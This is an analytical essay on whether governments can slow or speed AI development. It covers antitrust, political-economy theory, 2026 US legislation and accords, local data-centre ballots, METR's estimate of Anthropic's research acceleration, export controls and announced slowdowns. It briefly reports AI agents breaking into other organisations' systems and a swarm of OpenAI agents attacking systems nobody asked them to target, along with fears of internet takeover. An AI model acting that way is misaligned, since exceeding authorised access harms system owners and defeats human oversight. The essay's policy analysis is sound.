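The surest legal route is for the government to order the slowdown. Felstead notes that if a statute required developers to stop when their models crossed a specified threshold, the legal problem would largely disappear, because obeying the law isn't a conspiracy. An order would also replace five separate promises with one decision. But it would bind only developers within the government's reach, so the leader and the follower in the example might be countries. If two governments each had an independent 0.9 probability of keeping a promise,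 both would keep it 81 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for five companies. No competition law would prevent the governments from agreeing.

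## Do governments promote technology more readily than they restrain it?

A government can order a slowdown without any antitrust trouble, but only if it wants one. Many people who think technology can't be held back are predicting that governments will speed it up when they can and won't slow it down. Under one theory of politics, governments favour whoever stands to make money, which supports this prediction. Under another, modern governments give so many people the power to object that little gets built, which counts against it.

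### Who gains and who pays

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose 150 million taxpayers fund a $1 billion subsidy split equally among five companies. Each company gains $200 million, enough to pay for many lobbyists, while each taxpayer loses about $7. Even a taxpayer who resents the subsidy does best to let others campaign against it, because if they win she gets her $7 back whether or not she helped.

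In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson distinguished four kinds of politics by who gains from a policy and who bears its burdens. The table adds examples from AI.

| Who gains | Who pays | Wilson's name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | Many | Client politics | Subsidies for chip factories |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial politics | Compulsory safety reviews of AI models |
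| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | A data centre and its neighbours |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | A general tax rise to pay for research |

Safety rules usually belong in the second row. Wilson thought such laws do pass, but mostly when a skilled politician uses a scandal or a disaster. One example is the 1962 law that made American drug companies prove their products worked. Roots of Progress recounts that Senator Estes Kefauver had introduced his bill the year before, for reasons unrelated to thalidomide, and met opposition from his own party and the White House. When he heard about the birth defects, he took the story to the Washington Post, and Congress passed the law by October.

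Promotion has other advantages. Companies apply for grants but look for ways around rules, so a government that wants to restrain them has to define what it forbids, inspect companies and punish violations. A badly designed rule may restrain nobody, but even a wasteful subsidy pays for some research. And if a technology could bring military or economic power, a government that restrains it has to worry about rivals that don't. On the other hand, subsidies need a budget, while rules cost the treasury very little.

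### Vetoes protect whatever is already allowed

The opposing theory is based on how many people can block a project. A single refusal can stop a power station that needs a dozen permits, and officials have little reason to say yes. Roots of Progress argues that people blame regulators for accidents but not for delays. It quotes a former FDA official whose team was ready to approve a new form of insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Environmental reviews can take even longer. The 136 full environmental impact statements that US agencies finished in 2020 took more than 4.8 years on average.

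But a new law needs several approvals too. If a bill must pass a committee, the House, the Senate and the president, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of approving it, its chance of becoming law is about 6 per cent. George Tsebelis argues in *Veto Players* (2002) that the status quo is harder to change when more actors must consent. Vetoes therefore favour whatever happens when nobody acts, which can be either building or restraint.

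The FDA's default for new drugs has changed from allowing sales to blocking them. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell its drug if the FDA didn't respond within 60 days. Since 1962, a missed deadline has kept the drug off the market.

When government fails to act, whether an AI company can proceed depends on what it wants to do. In most of the United States, it can keep training models while the legislature is deadlocked, because it needs nobody's permission. But a data centre needs land, electricity and often a change in zoning, so a deadlocked council stops the company from building one.

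Olson's logic also gives different results at different levels of government. A data centre's neighbours live with its noise and power lines, while most of the people who use its services live elsewhere. In a national debate, the companies are the small group with a lot at stake. In a town, the neighbours are also such a group, and they have votes there. So both theories can be right, one about national policy on AI models and the other about local policy on data centres.

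### Money and faster permits

The American government has promoted AI under both parties. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories and gave them a 25 per cent tax credit, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in July 2025. The government was slow to spend the money, making its first award 16 months after the act passed. In October 2024 Congress exempted many of the subsidised factories from federal environmental review, because the reviews were delaying projects the government was helping to pay for.

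The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, called for lighter federal rules on AI, federal land for data centres and fewer environmental reviews of data centre projects. The same day, President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power. The order could not change zoning, which cities and counties control.

China and the European Union have comparable programmes. In January 2025 Chinese state investors set up an AI fund of 60 billion yuan, about $8 billion. That August the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan to spread the technology through the economy. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, most of it from private investors, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

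China and the EU also regulate AI more than the United States does. Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The EU's AI Act has imposed safety duties on the makers of the most powerful models since August 2025. If policy simply followed lobbying, such a law would be unlikely, because it imposes costs on a few rich companies for the public's benefit. But after companies complained about the Act's rules on high-risk uses, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them by up to 16 months.

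### One day in Washington

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after several AI companies had disclosed that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems. The accord has four layers of control: each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee the results (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

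None of these layers limits how fast a company develops AI. The accord has no penalties, and companies can apparently choose their own auditors and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord says turning the steps into law may make sense over time, and that Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start". In August, the government had similarly agreed a voluntary framework for the most advanced models and kept the text private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes smaller companies' annoyance.

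Earlier on 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, had asked the Senate to pass a compulsory version. Under his bill, as described in Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), a new AI Safety Board would set enforceable standards, and developers would have to give it access to new models at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and that was enough to stop the bill.

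Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). The objection blocked the shortcut but left the bill alive. We don't know how many other senators would have voted against it, so we can't conclude that one man overruled a Senate that wanted to act. Two weeks earlier, John Kennedy, a Republican, had tried the same shortcut for a bill to create an AI "kill switch" and also failed (The Express Tribune, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*).

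The ordinary route through committee was also blocked. Cruz said that he shared the worries about safety but that Warner's bill gave the board too much power and did nothing about the "patchwork" of state laws. He was working on his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and both told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that no committee would take it up before the November election. A draft from Senate negotiators would have let the government block unsafe models but also override state AI laws (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a bill would restrain AI while also freeing it from state rules, which is one reason agreement is hard. Warner said he hadn't spoken to a single senator of either party who thought Congress shouldn't act. If that is true, the Senate's difficulty was choosing among several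 possible laws, and the companies carried on as before in the meantime.

The most restrictive proposal was the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development. It hasn't become law, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that no vote had been scheduled on it, Kennedy's kill switch bill or a safety bill from the Republican Josh Hawley. By November, Casar's priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on using AI to build better AI (recursive self-improvement).

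### Restraint for the other side

Opponents of a slowdown mostly argued that the United States would lose its lead in AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium would cause the country to lose its lead over China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Trump told reporters that the country was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, adding that "whoever wins AI, wins" (TechRadar's feature *Pacing the Frontier*, which shares its name with the employees' statement).

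China's reaction to Amodei's call for a slowdown gave them some support. An editorial in the state-backed Global Times called his essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China (The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026)). This is the best-known phrase from the reaction, and it has often been wrongly credited to the Chinese government. The foreign ministry was less specific. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

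We can't tell from these statements whether China would refuse a slowdown that applied equally to everyone, because Amodei hadn't proposed one. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that his essay also asked the American government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them. He wrote that his measures would slow China enough to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" (quoted in Global Times, *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, 2026). Any government would probably reject an offer on those terms. He did say that pacing AI worldwide would eventually need China's cooperation.

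Military rivalry therefore makes governments want technology to advance faster at home and slower in rival countries. The United States has used export controls to restrict a rival's access to chips, so it evidently believes that restraint works.

### Forty ballots out of 41

Voters in American towns and counties went the other way. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres on 3 November 2026, and in 40 of them voters chose the side that limited or opposed construction. (The count depends on the definition: Political Wire's *One Town in America Voted in Favor of Data Centers* (2026) quotes Fortune's figure of 45, also with one exception.)

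| What voters did | Number of measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, a local vote on projects or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
| Rejected rezoning or another step towards construction | 6 |
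| Rejected a new review requirement (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 |

People's tendency to vote no on ballot measures they are unsure about can't explain these results, because opponents of data centres won in all 27 places where they needed a yes vote and all 13 where they needed a no. Harwood, a town of about 940 people, is the only place where voters helped the builders by rejecting a measure.

These votes are still weaker evidence about the whole country than 40 out of 41 suggests. A town that is happy with its data centre has little reason to hold a vote on it, and the United States has about 19,500 cities, towns and villages. Nine of the 40 votes were non-binding. A company turned away by one town can also try another, much as inventors moved between states to avoid taxes, although it will have lost time and the next town may have heard about the first. Most of these voters were not trying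 to slow AI, either. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), opponents complain about utility bills, water and air pollution.

Trump has sided with data centre developers. According to TechSpot, he said the only reason for a community to oppose data centres was wanting to end up "backwards and poor". But he can't make a county rezone land for them.

### Does fast progress create its own resistance?

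The ballots may be an early example of a more general pattern. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Anton Leicht argues that AI meets more resistance the faster it advances, so very fast progress tends to slow itself down. Of the three mechanisms he gives, he considers the weakest to be the one inside the companies, where rapid growth turns a research laboratory into a large business that has to attend to customers, marketing and lawyers.

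His second mechanism is competition for compute. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so decisions made today largely fix how much compute will exist in two years. If AI becomes much more useful in the meantime, customers will want more of that compute and less will be left for research. Leicht gives the example of an AI agent that can work for twice as long and is used twice as much, which takes four times the compute. Suppose this happens over a year at a company that uses half its compute to serve customers, while the compute needed for the same work falls to a third. Customers then need 1.33 times as much compute as before, or two-thirds of the total, and research's share drops from a half to a third.

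This probably works only for a while, because customers' payments buy the next generation of chips. Leicht himself says that companies must deploy their models widely to justify the investment they need, so deployment takes compute from research now but provides more later.

The third mechanism is political. Leicht compares the sudden mechanisation of weaving, which provoked riots, with the slower mechanisation of farming, which gave people time to move and find other work. He expects people to turn against AI, and politicians to follow them, if it takes over jobs and arts in years rather than decades. He thought it "extremely likely" that the Trump administration would crack down if AI companies began selling cheap replacements for office workers.

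That had not happened by December 2026, but AI had not yet caused sudden, widespread job losses either, so his prediction has not really been tested. The backlash so far has come from voters with local complaints, and it has affected data centres more than AI models. It still fits his broader claim, since a slower expansion would have put data centres near fewer people.

Leicht describes a pushback against acceleration that sceptics of restraint tend to leave out. If speeding AI up provokes opposition and slowing it down relieves some, then opposition will undo part of any acceleration. He concludes that even someone who wants AI as soon as possible has reason to moderate its pace. He considers four ways out of this pattern and thinks none particularly likely. In one, AI speeds up AI research so much that progress outruns the resistance, and he grants that anyone who expects this may not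 find his argument persuasive.

### Which theory fits AI better?

The Senate's failure to pass a safety law fits both theories, because companies had a lot to lose and a single senator could block the quick route. The ballots also fit both, because a data centre's neighbours have strong feelings and local law gives them a say. To tell the theories apart, we need to look at decisions that one person could make alone.

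Presidents make many such decisions. In October 2023 President Biden used an executive order to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, though he could have kept it without anyone else's approval. He has since used executive orders to speed up data centres and to make federal agencies call AI "super intelligence", but for safety he chose an unenforceable accord. At the national level, then, the preference for promotion was real and not just a result of deadlock. It is harder to say whether lobbying or fear of China explains it, since both favour promotion.

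Neither theory explains what the companies asked for. In Wilson's client politics, an industry with good access to the government gets what it wants. In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies publicly asked for regulation, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) describes their warnings as "slamming into political intransigence". Perhaps the industry is too divided to count as one interest, since a company that sells chips loses more from a slowdown than one that sells access to an existing model. Or perhaps some executives were asking for rules they didn't expect to get, as their critics suspect.

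A small group with a lot at stake can also lose in Congress without a veto. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, even though several large technology companies had supported the moratorium. Two months later California passed a law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

Most of the American evidence comes from 2025 and 2026, under one president. The previous administration both subsidised chip factories and required safety reports, so a government can promote AI and restrain it at the same time.

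## What has changed the pace of AI development so far?

The best-measured change in the pace of AI development is a speed-up at one company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In November 2026, outside researchers concluded that it was improving them about twice as fast as it had before October 2025. Nobody has measured a slowdown in the same way. American export controls have restricted China's supply of chips, but how much this slowed Chinese AI can only be inferred. The delays Anthropic announced at the end of November are too recent to have had a visible effect.

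### Private and public money

Companies' spending on AI equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is about 3 per cent of American GDP, although some of the money goes to other countries. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each peaked at 0.4 per cent.

Public subsidies are tiny in comparison. The $39 billion that Congress set aside for chip factories in 2022 would cover about two weeks of this spending, and China's $8 billion AI fund would cover three days. The American tax credit for chip factories has no fixed budget and may be worth more than the grants. To raise the total by 10 per cent, a government would have to find about $100 billion a year, and some of that would replace money that companies could have raised anyway. British tax relief worked best for firms short of cash, whereas the leading AI companies can raise enormous sums. Epoch AI's *Will financing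 bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's experience that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest companies are planning projects that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits.

A rule that deterred a tenth of the investment would remove the same $100 billion at little direct cost to the treasury, though investors and customers would lose out. So a government can probably reduce this spending more easily than it can add to it from its own budget. Faster permits and more electricity might speed up development more than grants would.

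Much of the money doesn't pay for research at the frontier. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories don't use a lot of the world's AI compute. Anthropic and OpenAI have taken a larger share of it, so their compute has grown faster than the world's total supply, but this can't go on indefinitely. Within a few years their growth may depend on how quickly chip factories and power stations can expand.

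Customers are paying for a growing share of AI's expansion. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the frontier companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year when he wrote in 2026. Most of the push behind AI comes from customers and investors, so the effect of any subsidy or restriction should be judged against the pace they would produce without it.

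### How METR measured the speed-up

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic let METR staff study its internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, and interview about 15 of its employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

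The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. METR compared the rate at which scores rose after October 2025 with the rate since March 2024. For models that Anthropic never released, METR used the date on which most employees got access, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Adding newer internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic document, to 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

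| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range is wider because benchmark scores have no natural unit. A rise from 150 to 160 may not be as large an advance as a rise from 140 to 150. That depends on how hard the tasks in between are, which METR had to make an assumption about. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions METR tried fit the data about as well as its main one. The benchmarks alone are therefore compatible with a speed-up of only 10 per cent.

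METR settled on about two partly because of other evidence, most of which isn't public. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, but a company with valuable trade secrets would also want to keep this information private. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

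Some other details should slightly lower confidence in the result. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. The team wasn't unanimous. The result concerns well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, so models may have improved less at messier work.

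But METR had little reason to exaggerate, and Anthropic's own private figures were similar. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration".

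The difference between just under two and just over two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic crosses it if its models improve twice as fast as their best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

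### How much of it came from AI?

METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, but with AI's help they tried many more ideas. But another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

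In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra shows how it can be consistent with models improving only twice as fast. Suppose better algorithms normally account for two-thirds of a model's improvement and extra training compute for the other third. If overall progress doubles while compute grows as before, the contribution from algorithms must rise from two-thirds to five-thirds of the original rate, or 2.5 times as much. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and the compute doesn't change, the researchers' work must increase by the square of 2.5, or about six times. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

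The blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts begun in 2024. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason step by step. AI agents were then too weak to have done much of the research. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, so its doubling might be the same one-time gain from training models to reason, a year later. This could also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since OpenAI had already sped up.

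METR partly agrees, because it thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Its 80 per cent figure is for a year later. The reasons for that figure are redacted, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is better. The result surprised some experts. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

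METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). AI still could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### The compute that tests the ideas

METR ruled out training compute, but a company also uses compute for research, to test new ideas before it trains a large model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this accounts for so much of the speed-up that AI's share falls below half. He uses a formula of Greenblatt's:

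software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour includes work by both AI and people, and software progress is the rate at which training methods improve. The exponents add to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles progress. The elasticity of substitution between the inputs is exactly 1, which falls between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting cases, though not at their numerical midpoint.

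Suppose AI doubles the work that a company's researchers can do. They then have twice as many ideas ready to test, which makes extra compute more valuable. If compute costs the same as before, the company does best to buy more until it has doubled its compute too, because at that point one more chip adds exactly as much progress as it did originally.

| Case | Labour | Research compute | Software progress |
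|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI helps | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI helps, compute stays the same | 2 | 1 | 1.46 |
| Compute doubles, AI doesn't help | 1 | 2 | 1.37 |
| AI helps and compute doubles | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Measured in ratios, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the doubling and compute for 45 per cent. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 per cent, attributing 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research compute. The other 20 per cent remains unexplained.

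This doesn't show that Anthropic increased its research compute in proportion. Tadepalli infers it from what a sensible company would do. His weakest assumption is that each extra unit of compute costs the same, since a company that can't buy more chips has to take them from customers or from training. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, AI's share would reach the full 80 per cent if the cost of one more unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold each time compute doubled. Tadepalli thinks a frontier company is unlikely to have been that constrained, or to have left its compute unchanged for a whole year. Records of Anthropic's research compute could settle the question. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing how AI companies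 allocate compute.

METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because their percentages measure different things. If a rule had stopped Anthropic from using AI in its research, the company would have had no reason to buy the extra compute, and progress in the example would have stayed at 1. When judging that rule, the whole doubling should therefore be attributed to AI. If a rule had frozen research compute but allowed AI, progress would have risen to 1.46. Tadepalli's division is the right one for judging a limit on compute, and it makes such a limit look more useful than METR's figure does. A limit on compute may also be easier to enforce than a limit on AI use, because an inspector can count chips more easily than find out what researchers have asked an AI model to do.

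### What export controls did to Chinese developers

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the H800, a chip for the Chinese market that calculated nearly as fast as its best chip but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. A year later the government banned sales of the H800 to China, so Nvidia designed the much weaker H20. The government stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is far more powerful than the H20, if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue.

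So this is one of the few AI policies that a government has both tightened and loosened. The effects of these changes would be hard to separate, because they came so close together and companies anticipated so many of them. This limits the policy's value as a test of whether restraint works as well as acceleration. Chinese companies stockpiled chips when they expected a ban. They also rented data centres abroad, bought smuggled chips and switched some of their work to chips from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

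Chinese companies also adapted their research to the US chip export controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s. Its engineers wrote their own code to get round the slow connections between chips, used less precise arithmetic, and designed the model so that only about a twentieth of it was active for each word. The final training run would have cost less than $6 million at rental prices, not counting earlier experiments. DeepSeek used chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that the chip ban was a bigger problem for the company than money. V3 is therefore weaker evidence that the controls failed than many people took it to be.

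Chinese developers have much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. The gap with OpenAI was even wider. Export controls can't explain all of the gap, because MiniMax and Zhipu AI are also much smaller companies with less money. Epoch AI describes many developers of open models as short of compute too, and some of them are in countries where they can buy any chip they can afford.

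In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, a smaller gap than a tenfold difference in compute would suggest. By Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, a company with a tenth of the compute and the same researchers would progress between 2.2 and 10 times more slowly, so over two years it would fall a further 13 to 22 months behind. Chinese companies probably avoided this partly through efficient engineering and partly by copying, including distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

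A lag is also different from a slower pace. A company that stays six months behind the leader for two years is moving as fast as the leader. The controls could have set Chinese developers back at the start without slowing them since. Or the controls might still be slowing them a great deal, with copying making up the difference. In that case Chinese progress would depend heavily on American progress, and a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well. The evidence doesn't settle which is true.

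The chip export controls could not slow the frontier directly, because American companies set it. They may have sped it up slightly by leaving more chips for American buyers. Supporters of the controls think more is needed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists three bills on restricting China that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to pass, including one on chip security.

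### Announced slowdowns

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. A statement alone doesn't slow development, but the companies would find these employees' work the hardest to replace, and Amodei adopted their phrase two months later.

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two before models reach critical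 abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

He said that pacing did not mean halting training. The only step Anthropic took alone was to promise outside evaluators the same access as employees, and the evaluators have since started work. Their access makes a slowdown easier to verify but doesn't cause one. METR took measurements covering the weeks before and after the essay and found that Anthropic was moving faster than ever.

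On 30 November Anthropic announced its first specific delays, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The start moved from November to January (Slashdot, *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model*, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). According to Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, the work of getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions.

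Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable models. Amodei wants a law that would set this wait at perhaps 60 to 90 days for every frontier company, with a government agency able to extend it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. That pause restricts deployment more than development, since an unreleased model can still help Anthropic's own researchers.

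No one has quantified the effect of any of these measures on the pace of AI. Even if the pretraining delay lasts six weeks, the company may lose less than six weeks of progress, because experiments can continue in the meantime.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost absurdly short. He calculates that if an AI that nobody can control is six model generations away, the waits would add up to 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After reading the new essay, he thought slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison. He wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do, and objects that it won't adopt the longer waits until they do too.

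Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also believes that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, because recruits and customers reward such practices, but he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz responds to this admission by arguing that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. He adds that a company could set a good example from second place, which Amodei concedes would work to some extent.

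Other critics suspect that talk of danger is good for business, since a warning that a product is almost too powerful can also advertise it. In June Anthropic had published figures on how much Claude was speeding up its work, and said that it would slow down only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public. The November delay fits this suspicion less well. It came 11 days after a share sale that raised $81 billion, when there was no longer an offering to promote. It also went further than Anthropic's June position, because the company delayed without waiting for anyone else. But a company with that much new money can easily afford a six-week delay, so the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if slowing down became expensive.

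OpenAI has proposed a way for companies to slow down without a joint agreement. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that each company adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A company would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss figures, which AI companies rarely do. He welcomed the idea but warned that pretraining loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss while its models kept getting more capable.

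## How much would particular measures change the pace of AI?

Forecasters have used models of AI research to estimate how much Anthropic's delays and other measures would change the pace of AI. They estimate that cutting a company's compute to a tenth would slow its progress by a factor of about six, while starting one training run six weeks late would set it back only two or three days.

### Why compute works in both directions

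Compute is the input to AI that governments can most easily both supply and withhold. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gave an early and detailed explanation. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can measure computing power, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and a few companies control key steps in making them. Governments were already paying for chip production at home and restricting sales to rivals. The paper lists changing the overall pace of AI progress as one possible use of this control, though its 19 authors disagreed about which uses were desirable.

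A company that publishes a better training method speeds up its rivals, and nobody can take the method back afterwards. Handing out chips is easier to reverse, because a government can stop supplying them or order their owners to switch them off.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that an advantage in compute will be worth more as AI improves, because compute can also run AI systems that do research.

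Adding compute still takes longer than removing it, and construction time is only one reason. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* suggests that investors would rather fund increases of about tenfold one at a time, checking the returns on each before paying for the next.

Control over compute can also weaken. Sastry and colleagues warn that better chips and algorithms let developers build equally capable models with less hardware, that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, and that restrictions encourage smuggling and rival supply chains.

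### What a tenfold cut would do

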